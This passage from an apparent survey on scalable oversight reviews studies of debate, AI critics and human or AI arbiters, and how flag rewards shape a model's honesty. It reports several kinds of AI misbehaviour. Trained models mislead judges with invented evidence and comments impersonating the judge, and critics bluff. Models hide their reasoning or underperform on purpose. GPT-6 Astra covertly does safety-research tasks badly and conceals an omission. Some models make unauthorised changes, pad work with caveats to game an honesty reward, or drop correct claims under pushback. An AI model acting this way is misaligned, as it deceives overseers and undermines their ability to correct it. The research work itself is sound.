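AI judges are cheaper than people, but Carro and colleagues found that reading debates didn't always make them more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold true or false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels. When all three judges were copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, whereas the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. Larger panels were no more accurate. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that combined different models and personas.

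*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of this variation. Its set-up is similar to a label audit. One model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic with no assigned side agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct.

The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked less when a critic was present. In one combination, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself fell from 82% to 31%. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

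A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A flag may therefore need only one specific objection, such as an input that makes a program fail. But in the three successful combinations, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's own, so letting the critic decide would have worked about as well.

### Looking for the crux

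Jiang and colleagues tested how well two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could judge disagreements between two other models. They used 620 questions from graduate-level tests, chosen because the two models disagreed without being told to and exactly one of them was right.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge, after reading two independent advisers | 57.0% |
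| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better model of the pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

The debates were no more useful than picking one of the two models' answers at random, which would be right half the time. Disagreement resolution did much better, but always trusting the better model would have done better still. In each pair the same model was better on all three tests, so a developer could do this knowing only which model was more reliable overall.

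The judges also rarely arbitrated. The two models reached agreement in 607 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605. The result therefore depended almost entirely on which model switched to the other's answer.

GPT-4o readily gave up its answer, whether right or wrong. About half of its decisions were switches from the wrong answer to the right one, and 36% were the reverse. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution scored 56.5%, lower than two independent advisers (59.3%) or Claude alone (64.4%). The other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did better together than either model did alone, scoring 67.6% compared with 64.9% for Kimi.

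Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both models settle on the wrong answer. A reviewer who sees only the final answers won't know that the models disagreed, so a system that uses this format should record each model's first answer.

With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, perhaps because those judges could follow the arguments. The researchers assume that both models are honest and acknowledge that neither format is safe if one isn't.

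### Confirmation bias

People tend to notice and favour evidence for what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An arbiter who expects the model to be right may therefore look for reasons to agree with it.

An early result suggested that people could settle such disputes well. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the assistant. That strategy works only as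 long as people know things that the model doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects in which most people have no such advantage, including law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with help from an OpenAI chatbot. Half first read arguments the AI had written for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both sides did help on the questions the AI got wrong.

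In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The group with the list was right on 73% of questions, the group without it on 74%, and GPT-4 on 75%.

Participants recorded their own view before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they were more confident in that answer after doing their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any part of the answer may have made people more confident in it.

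Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that an arbiter should finish the research before seeing the model's verdict, and that recording only a first impression beforehand may not be enough.

### When a weaker judge beats the model

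*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to apply the break-even rule. In the study, 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

In 223 sessions, the single adviser argued against the judge's first answer, much as a model does when it flags a supervisor's label. When the adviser was right, 75% of judges switched to the right answer, but only 49% kept the right answer when the adviser was wrong. The published results for debate imply that judges corrected 45% of their wrong answers and kept 85% of their right ones. Debate made judges more reluctant to change their minds, whether they were right or wrong.

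If m is the share of disputes in which the model is right, then:

judge's accuracy on disputes = m × share of wrong answers corrected + (1 − m) × share of right answers kept

The table applies this formula to both formats:

| Model right in disputes | Keep the label | Override it | Judge hears the model | Judge hears a debate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 57% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 62% | 65% |
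| 60% | 40% | 60% | 65% | 61% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 72% | 49% |

Debate works best when the model is right in about 25% to 54% of disputes, and a single adviser works best when the model is right in about 54% to 66%. Above that, overriding the label is more accurate than either. A baseline in which the adviser is wrong half the time therefore favours debate, but a single adviser may work better when the model's flags are usually right.

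In the running example, the model is right in 75% of the 2,000 disputes. Judges like these would bring the total to about 8,870 correct answers after hearing the model and about 8,600 after a debate, compared with 9,000 from overriding every label.

These estimates are rough, because judges who knew that the model was usually right would probably defer to it more often. The researchers also assigned the adviser's position, and a model might argue differently for an answer it had chosen itself.

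The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment would find it even harder to beat a capable model. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on about 85% of the same kind of questions before reading any debate, compared with 65% for the best human voting method. If its errors were unrelated to people's, it would be right in about 85% of its disputes with people who were only guessing.

A less capable judge can still help with selected disputes. In the earlier example of a limited review budget, the model was right in only 40% of the 400 hardest disputes, so keeping the supervisor's labels gave 240 correct answers. At the rates Rahman and colleagues observed, debating each of those cases would raise the number to about 275.

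## Can a model win a dispute it should lose by arguing well?

When a model gives reasons for flagging a label, an arbiter who can check them may find out who is right, but one who can't may simply find them convincing. The reasons improve arbitration only if they help the arbiter tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just making the arbiter more likely to agree with the model.

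Suppose an arbiter can't distinguish correct flags from mistaken ones and upholds the same share, a, of both. If the model is right in a share m of disputes, then:

arbiter's accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)

In the running example, the model is right in 75% of disputes. An arbiter who upholds half of the flags, regardless of whether the model is right, makes the correct decision 50% of the time. More convincing arguments might raise the share upheld to 80% and the arbiter's accuracy to 65%. Overriding every disputed label would still be more accurate, at 75%, and would require no reviews. If the model were right in only 40% of disputes, the same arguments would lower the arbiter's accuracy from 50% to 44%.

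### Explanations for people who can't check the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how well people judged a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25, which differed only in what they saw alongside the answer. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

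| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Explanation in favour | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
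| The model's full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

One-sided explanations raised acceptance of answers from 57.3% to 66.0%. Most of the increase was in right answers, but people accepted more wrong ones too. Showing people arguments for and against an answer did not change overall acceptance, but they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Their accuracy was the same as that of people who saw arguments for and against.

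Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, people accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was about 15 points with a one-sided explanation or a summary, and about 21 points with a two-sided explanation or the full reasoning. Each group also made only about 200 judgements, so differences of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

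The problems most relevant to a weak arbiter are those that people said they couldn't solve at all. On these, accuracy was 58.9% with the full reasoning, 56.7% with two-sided arguments, and 51.2% with one-sided explanations.

The results also depend on the share of answers that were right. If three-quarters had been right and people had behaved the same way, readers of the full reasoning would have judged correctly about 68% of the time and readers of two-sided arguments about 64%, compared with 75% for accepting every answer.

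A developer can't find the best format by asking arbiters which one they like. People called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other format, and the full reasoning in 56.5%. They were right less often when they found the full reasoning helpful (56% of the time) than when they didn't (67%), and they accepted 87% of the answers in the first case and 36% in the second.

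### AI judges and plausible explanations

The readiness to agree is easier to see in AI judges, because researchers can give them the same answer with and without an explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models this way on answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation. A plain explanation reduced this to 29.7%. It also reduced the share of right answers they rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

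Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two effects:

discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

threshold = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower threshold means the judge accepts answers more readily. With the average figures above, the threshold falls from −0.46 to −0.84, while discrimination changes little, from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and also found a clear fall in the threshold and no clear change in discrimination.

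Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges' gains on right answers nearly offset their extra mistakes on wrong ones. A developer who tracks only an arbiter's accuracy could therefore miss a large drop in its ability to catch errors.

Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats, reduced judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about as much as plain explanations did. Generic text with no information about the case made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, so the content of the explanations did matter. An honest model that clearly explains its reasoning for a wrong answer could therefore mislead these judges as much as a model trying to persuade them.

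Knowing the subject only partly helped judges resist persuasive wrong answers. On a set of easy questions, where the judges could answer 93% correctly by themselves, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without an argument and 77% with a persuasive one. The effect also varied widely between judges. In the main test, the eight open models lost about 20 points when an explanation was added, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

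### More accurate models don't make their errors easier to find

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better models also write explanations that expose their own mistakes, using a score called balanced verifiability. A rater judges each answer first without the explanation and then with it. The cases fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first judgement was right. The score is the average of the rater's accuracy with the explanation in each group, so easy cases and right answers can't dominate it. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5.

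Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. The researchers also followed Tulu 3.1, an open model, through its training. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose by up to 56 points, but its score barely changed. On wrong answers that had initially fooled raters, the explanation helped them reach the correct verdict 72% of the time midway through training. This fell to 60% after the next stage, which used pairs of answers to train the model to favour the preferred one.

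Most of the raters were AI models. In a small study, 19 students judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. The results show that an arbiter's task can get harder as a model improves, but they don't prove that better models write more misleading explanations. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain may be hard to spot however the model explains them.

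### When training rewards persuasion

The models discussed so far had no chance to learn which arguments persuade their judge. If a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the model will make winning arguments more often whether or not they are right, which is known as judge hacking.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that tested this risk on people. The researchers trained two small models against automatic stand-ins for human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version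 of the experiment. The same measure rose by 18.3 points for programs. The trained models invented evidence to support their answers about the stories, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

Later work casts doubt on how typical this was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. The model in training was given so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed this in one version and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. Even with the shortened stories restored, the newer model didn't hack its reward, though it learned very little.

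Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that those particular models misled people still stands. They also accept that training on human approval can reward deception. But the size of the effect doesn't show how large it would be in ordinary training. If a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the model can increase its reward only by sounding more convincing. An arbiter who rules on disputes far beyond their knowledge would be in much the same position as that reward model.

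### Adding a critic during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The judge didn't see the true answers, which the researchers kept for measuring the results.

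In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who read the solution and wrote a short reply before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Its most striking trick was to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

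With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers, but this was only about two percentage points. The 45% figure isn't comparable with the PGRs earlier in this reference, which start from the supervisor's own accuracy. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself. Measured from that baseline, the PGR would be about 0.56 with the judge alone and 0.76 with the critic.

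The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines afterwards is risky to use. The drawback is slower training. The experiment also covered only mathematics problems with definite answers.

The team also tried simpler changes. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster hacking, and having the model write in short numbered steps lowered the peak. Debates with a critic that didn't learn alongside the model were no better than the judge alone. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, critics bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the model reply to the critic then made up for much of the judge's weakness.

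### When the critic fools the judge

A critic can also exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which the model's solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect that the mathematics problems were too easy for the model, which led the experimenters to restrict the model's reasoning. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing one factor at a time.

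The contrast matters for flags because developers can use debate either to train a model to give better answers or to settle disputes over labels. Unreliable verdicts may be tolerable during training, but a judge who rejects correct answers because of a harsh critique is no use for settling disputes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an earlier study, did report more accurate judges after training, but according to Kenton and colleagues it assigned a debater the wrong side half of the time.

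Instructions did little to restrain the critics in the DeepMind experiment. One version told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm solutions that were correct, and early in training it often did. But its reward came only from votes against the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded and looked for faults in the wording of the problem, just as a critic without the instruction did.

A critic may know the truth and still be unable to convey it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by the true answers. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when that was its task. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

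### Two-sided arguments

Presenting both sides has the most varied support of the remedies for persuasion, though no single result is decisive. It gave the lowest false trust in Palod and colleagues' study, but each group had only 25 people, so the result could be chance. The small gain from reading both sides in Recchia and colleagues' study, described earlier, could also be chance. The training experiment is stronger evidence that an opponent can protect a judge, but the judge in that experiment was an AI model.

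A single model can also write both sides of the argument. Palod and colleagues had one model write the case for and against each answer after the fact. A developer could attach a similar pair of arguments to each flag, which would add little to the arbiter's work beyond the extra reading.

### Evidence in place of rhetoric

Changing an explanation's style does little to expose errors unless its content changes too. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations in numbered steps, in formal prose and in simpler language, and all three styles made errors in school mathematics harder to detect. Expressing doubt where the model was least confident hardly helped, because its confidence often didn't reflect whether it was right.

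Information from outside the explanation did help. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared each solution with the model's other attempts and pointed out where they conflicted. This raised the verifiability score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Many developers won't have a stronger model, but they could check claims against a database or the original documents.

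People will use evidence if it is easy to reach. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI fact-checker, with two source documents available on the same screen. They relied on its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation of the verdict, or of the system's uncertainty, did not clearly change how often they relied on it.

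However, explanations reduced checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. Every group had access to the documents, so the study doesn't show how much the documents improved decisions. The best evidence on that comes from Jain and colleagues' labelling experiment, in which quoted evidence raised accuracy and the AI's verdict led people to copy its mistakes.

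Material that looks like evidence can mislead. In another test by Cai and colleagues, AI judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers about objects in photographs. Adding a plain explanation lowered this to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object named in the wrong answer lowered it further, to 50.3%, although the box showed only where the object was. Evidence attached to a flag should therefore bear on the disputed point.

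### Length limits

The only evidence on limiting the critic's length comes from training against an AI judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case, because the judge favoured long replies. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, though at 150 words critics used more bold type and emphatic language, and could occasionally dominate.

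The researchers acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. They expect critics to hack the judge unless something restrains them, but would prefer a restraint that lets critics say more. With human arbiters, a length limit would at least save review time. None of these experiments varied the length of the arguments people read, so it is unknown whether a limit would also make arbiters more accurate.

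### A blind first judgement

An arbiter who decides before seeing the model's answer at least has an independent view to compare with it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed decisions by 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each participant made an initial choice, saw an AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%.

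When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong, so making a first judgement didn't stop them from giving up correct answers. Written explanations made people with no experience of AI switch even more often, 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Almost all of that effect was a greater willingness to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. People with experience of AI switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong.

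Those figures don't show whether deciding first is better than seeing the AI's answer immediately, but Spillner and colleagues cite earlier experiments that compared the two. In one, deciding first improved the joint performance of people and the AI, and in another it made people less likely to agree with the AI. Some of that reluctance may be misplaced. In the student study, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it, so an arbiter who has worked hard on a case may also resist a correct flag.

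AI judges benefited too, but unevenly. When Cai and colleagues had ten of them answer the question themselves before judging, the judges rejected persuasively argued wrong answers 13% more often on average. Telling the judges to decide conservatively increased these rejections by 25%. That instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but slightly lowered another's, so a developer would have to test it on the specific judge being used, with right and wrong answers tested separately.

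## Will a model flag honestly when its flags affect its training?

A developer could use an arbiter's rulings on flags as training data, rewarding the model for upheld flags and penalising it for rejected ones to teach it to object only with good reason. This would train the model to predict the arbiter's rulings. If the arbiter makes mistakes, the model may learn to keep quiet about real errors, or to raise objections that are wrong but likely to be upheld.

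### When flagging pays

Suppose an upheld flag earns a reward of b, a rejected flag costs a penalty of c, and silence earns nothing. If u is the probability that the arbiter upholds the flag, then:

expected reward for flagging = u × b − (1 − u) × c

This is above zero when u is greater than c / (b + c). With b = 1 and c = 3, flagging raises the model's expected reward only if the arbiter is more than 75% likely to agree.

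That probability can be far from the probability that the model is right. Let p be the chance that the model is right, h the share of correct flags that the arbiter upholds, and f the share of wrong ones:

u = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If a model is 90% sure the label is wrong, and the arbiter upholds 60% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, its flag has a 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 56% chance of being upheld. The flag would lose 0.76 on average. Even complete certainty would raise the chance only to 60%, so with this arbiter and this penalty, the model always does better by staying silent than by flagging honestly.

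The model doesn't have to work any of this out. If flags lose reward on average, reinforcement learning will tend to make them rarer.

In practice, reviewers sometimes reject correct warnings. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed alerts about real problems in its training environments as false alarms. The mammography arbiters described earlier also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer.

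Persuasion causes the opposite problem, too much flagging. Suppose an upheld flag earns 1 and a rejected flag loses 3. If a model can persuade the arbiter 80% of the time whether or not it is right, a flag earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. The model therefore gains by flagging a label even when it thinks the label is correct. This is a form of judge hacking in which training also rewards the decision to flag.

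The model may also get a reward s for matching the supervisor's label, which it gives up by flagging. The threshold then rises to (c + s) / (b + c). With b = 1, c = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 75% instead of 50%. If the reward for matching the label is as large as the reward for an upheld flag, the model can never do better by flagging than by matching.

### Rewards can bring the wrong disputes to the arbiter

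The size of the penalty also affects which disputes a model raises. In the earlier example of a limited review budget, the model was right in 95% of one group of 1,000 disputes, 65% of a group of 600, and 40% of a group of 400. Suppose the model can tell these groups apart, and the arbiter upholds 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones. The arbiter would then uphold 86%, 62% and 42% of flags in the three groups.

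The model could also flag the 8,000 labels it agrees with. Since 500 of those are wrong, such a flag would succeed about 15% of the time. The table assumes that b = 1 and that the supervisor's label stands wherever the model doesn't flag it.

| Penalty for a rejected flag | Chance of success needed | Labels flagged | Correct labels out of 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 75% | 1,000 | 8,850 |
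| 1 | 50% | 1,600 | 9,180 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2,000 | 9,300 |
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 9,000 |

With a penalty of 3, the model flags only the group of disputes in which it is nearly always right and more accurate than the arbiter. It doesn't flag the other 1,000 disputes, where a review would help most, so no one reviews them.

Without a penalty, the model flags every label. The arbiter then has to review all 10,000 and changes some correct ones to wrong ones, so no more labels end up correct than if the model had silently overridden every label it disputed. This assumes the arbiter stays 90% accurate throughout, but a person would probably tire and make more mistakes.

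A penalty of 0.5 works well here, but the best value depends on the arbiter. With the weaker arbiter above, a penalty of 1 would already stop the model from flagging anything outside the first group. A developer would have to measure h and f, and measure them again whenever the arbiter or the model's way of arguing changed.

### Asking for a probability instead

The developer could avoid choosing a penalty by asking the model for a probability and then deciding which cases to review. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it actually holds. The best known is the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the result:

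penalty = (r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the arbiter upholds the flag and 0 otherwise. If the real chance of success is u, the average penalty is:

(r − u)² + u × (1 − u)

Only the first part depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals u. In the case above, the model's average penalty is about 0.25 if it reports 56% and 0.36 if it reports 90%. The scoring rule has produced an honest forecast of the verdict, but a developer who reads that forecast as the model's confidence in its own answer will badly underestimate that confidence.

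If the report is instead scored against the truth, so that y is 1 when the model is right, the same algebra makes 90% the best report, whatever the arbiter thinks. The truth may come from a later outcome, such as a biopsy, or from trusted labels, which don't have to be perfect. If they are right 98% of the time on yes-or-no cases, the best report is 88.4%. The developer also doesn't need to check every case. Scoring a random one in 20 makes the average penalty smaller but leaves the best report unchanged, as long as the model can't tell which cases will be checked.

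Later outcomes can be misleading if they are known only for flags the arbiter upholds. In the German screening study, women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had no further tests. A developer who scored only upheld flags would be measuring how often the model is right when the arbiter agrees with it. In the example, that is 0.54 / 0.56, or about 96%, so training would push the model to overstate its confidence. To correct this, the developer also needs the true answers for some of the rejected flags.

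The arbiter also shouldn't see the model's forecast if the developer will score that forecast against the arbiter's verdict. If seeing "95% sure" makes the arbiter more likely to agree, the model can improve its score by exaggerating its confidence.

An experiment on deliberate underperformance illustrates the difference between training on verdicts and training on verified answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes how researchers trained a model to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases, then tried to recover its real ability with weaker models as supervisors. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to give wrong answers that convinced the weak supervisor.

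Training the model to imitate ten verified answers recovered 83–99% of its performance. Using the same ten answers to assign rewards failed, because the model never tried the correct answers that would have been rewarded. This is only an analogy for flagging, but a model that has stopped flagging would likewise need examples of good flags to imitate before any reward could help.

### Penalties that teach concealment

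Most of the evidence comes from related behaviour, such as admitting a shortcut or objecting to a task. These results don't measure how often a model disputes labels after its developer has rewarded or penalised it for doing so.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the models to hide their intent. A developer who counted only openly stated plans to cheat could therefore mistake concealment for an improvement.

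That penalty applied to private reasoning, while a penalty for rejected flags applies to messages to a person. The same pattern could still occur, because a drop in rejected flags may mean either that the model makes fewer mistaken objections or that it has stopped reporting its disagreements.

Models can also fail to disclose things even when they face no penalty for disclosing them. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes a test in which researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that learned to exploit a faulty scoring system disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. These models are old, but newer ones have shown related problems.

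### Poor work in place of an objection

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) comes closer to the choice between flagging a disagreement and staying silent. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could have refused tasks openly, but it sometimes did them badly without saying so.

The researchers wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety versions and 16% on the others. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, explains how the gap changed as the researchers left out certain attempts:

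| Attempts left out | Remaining gap in completion |
|---|---:|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those in which the reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also those in which the reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Open refusals therefore explain little of the gap, while ethical doubts accompanied most of it. In one case, Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of the data a researcher had asked for and decided not to mention the omission in its summary. If Astra had objected openly, the researcher could have reconsidered the request or given it to another model.

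The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found that, in one test, a grader used in training scored covert underperformance higher than open refusal or full completion. That would reward silence in the way described above, but the researchers couldn't establish that it caused the behaviour. A dataset from another stage of training may also have contributed. When they subtracted the dataset's effect from the finished model, the gap disappeared, although developers don't normally adjust models this way.

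OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes Marcus Williams on the study. He suggests that the model finds some tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse outright. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%, so telling a model to be cautious may not make it flag more.

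According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. In a simulated AI laboratory that Anthropic used to test models from the same period, one model secretly changed the work instead of refusing or escalating, while several others made unauthorised changes but disclosed them.

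### Giving way to a person who objects

Models may also learn to agree with people because people prefer it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traced this tendency partly to biases in human preference data. It also cites a study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user simply asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

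Alnasser and colleagues tested 14 models with objections that offered no evidence, such as "That's completely false." The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model, but the models' behaviour didn't consistently follow their capability.

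The researchers didn't record whether the original claims were right, so they can't say how often the models were wrong to back down. The situation also differs slightly from a disputed label, because the model answers first and the person objects afterwards. The results still suggest that some models would withdraw a correct flag if a supervisor simply repeated the label.

To measure this, a developer should record the model's answer separately from its wording. Models apologised in a third of the replies, and in 59% of those cases they did not change their claim. In health advice, 57% of replies referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor, and a careless reviewer could count these referrals as either agreement or a flag.

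### When flagging too much pays

Kalai and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either an error or "I don't know", a guess can only help. A model asked for a stranger's birthday would score better on average by naming any date than by admitting ignorance. The formula for flags gives the same result when c = 0.

Rewarding candour can also lead a model to add too many caveats. Xataka reports that in February 2026, during the training of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling up warnings and qualifications, which raised its score. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

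This is the closest case here to over-flagging, although the model was qualifying its own work, not disputing labels. A grader that counts caveats gives useful and defensive warnings the same credit. Rewarding the number of flags would have the same flaw and also use up reviewers' time.

### Rewarding disclosure separately

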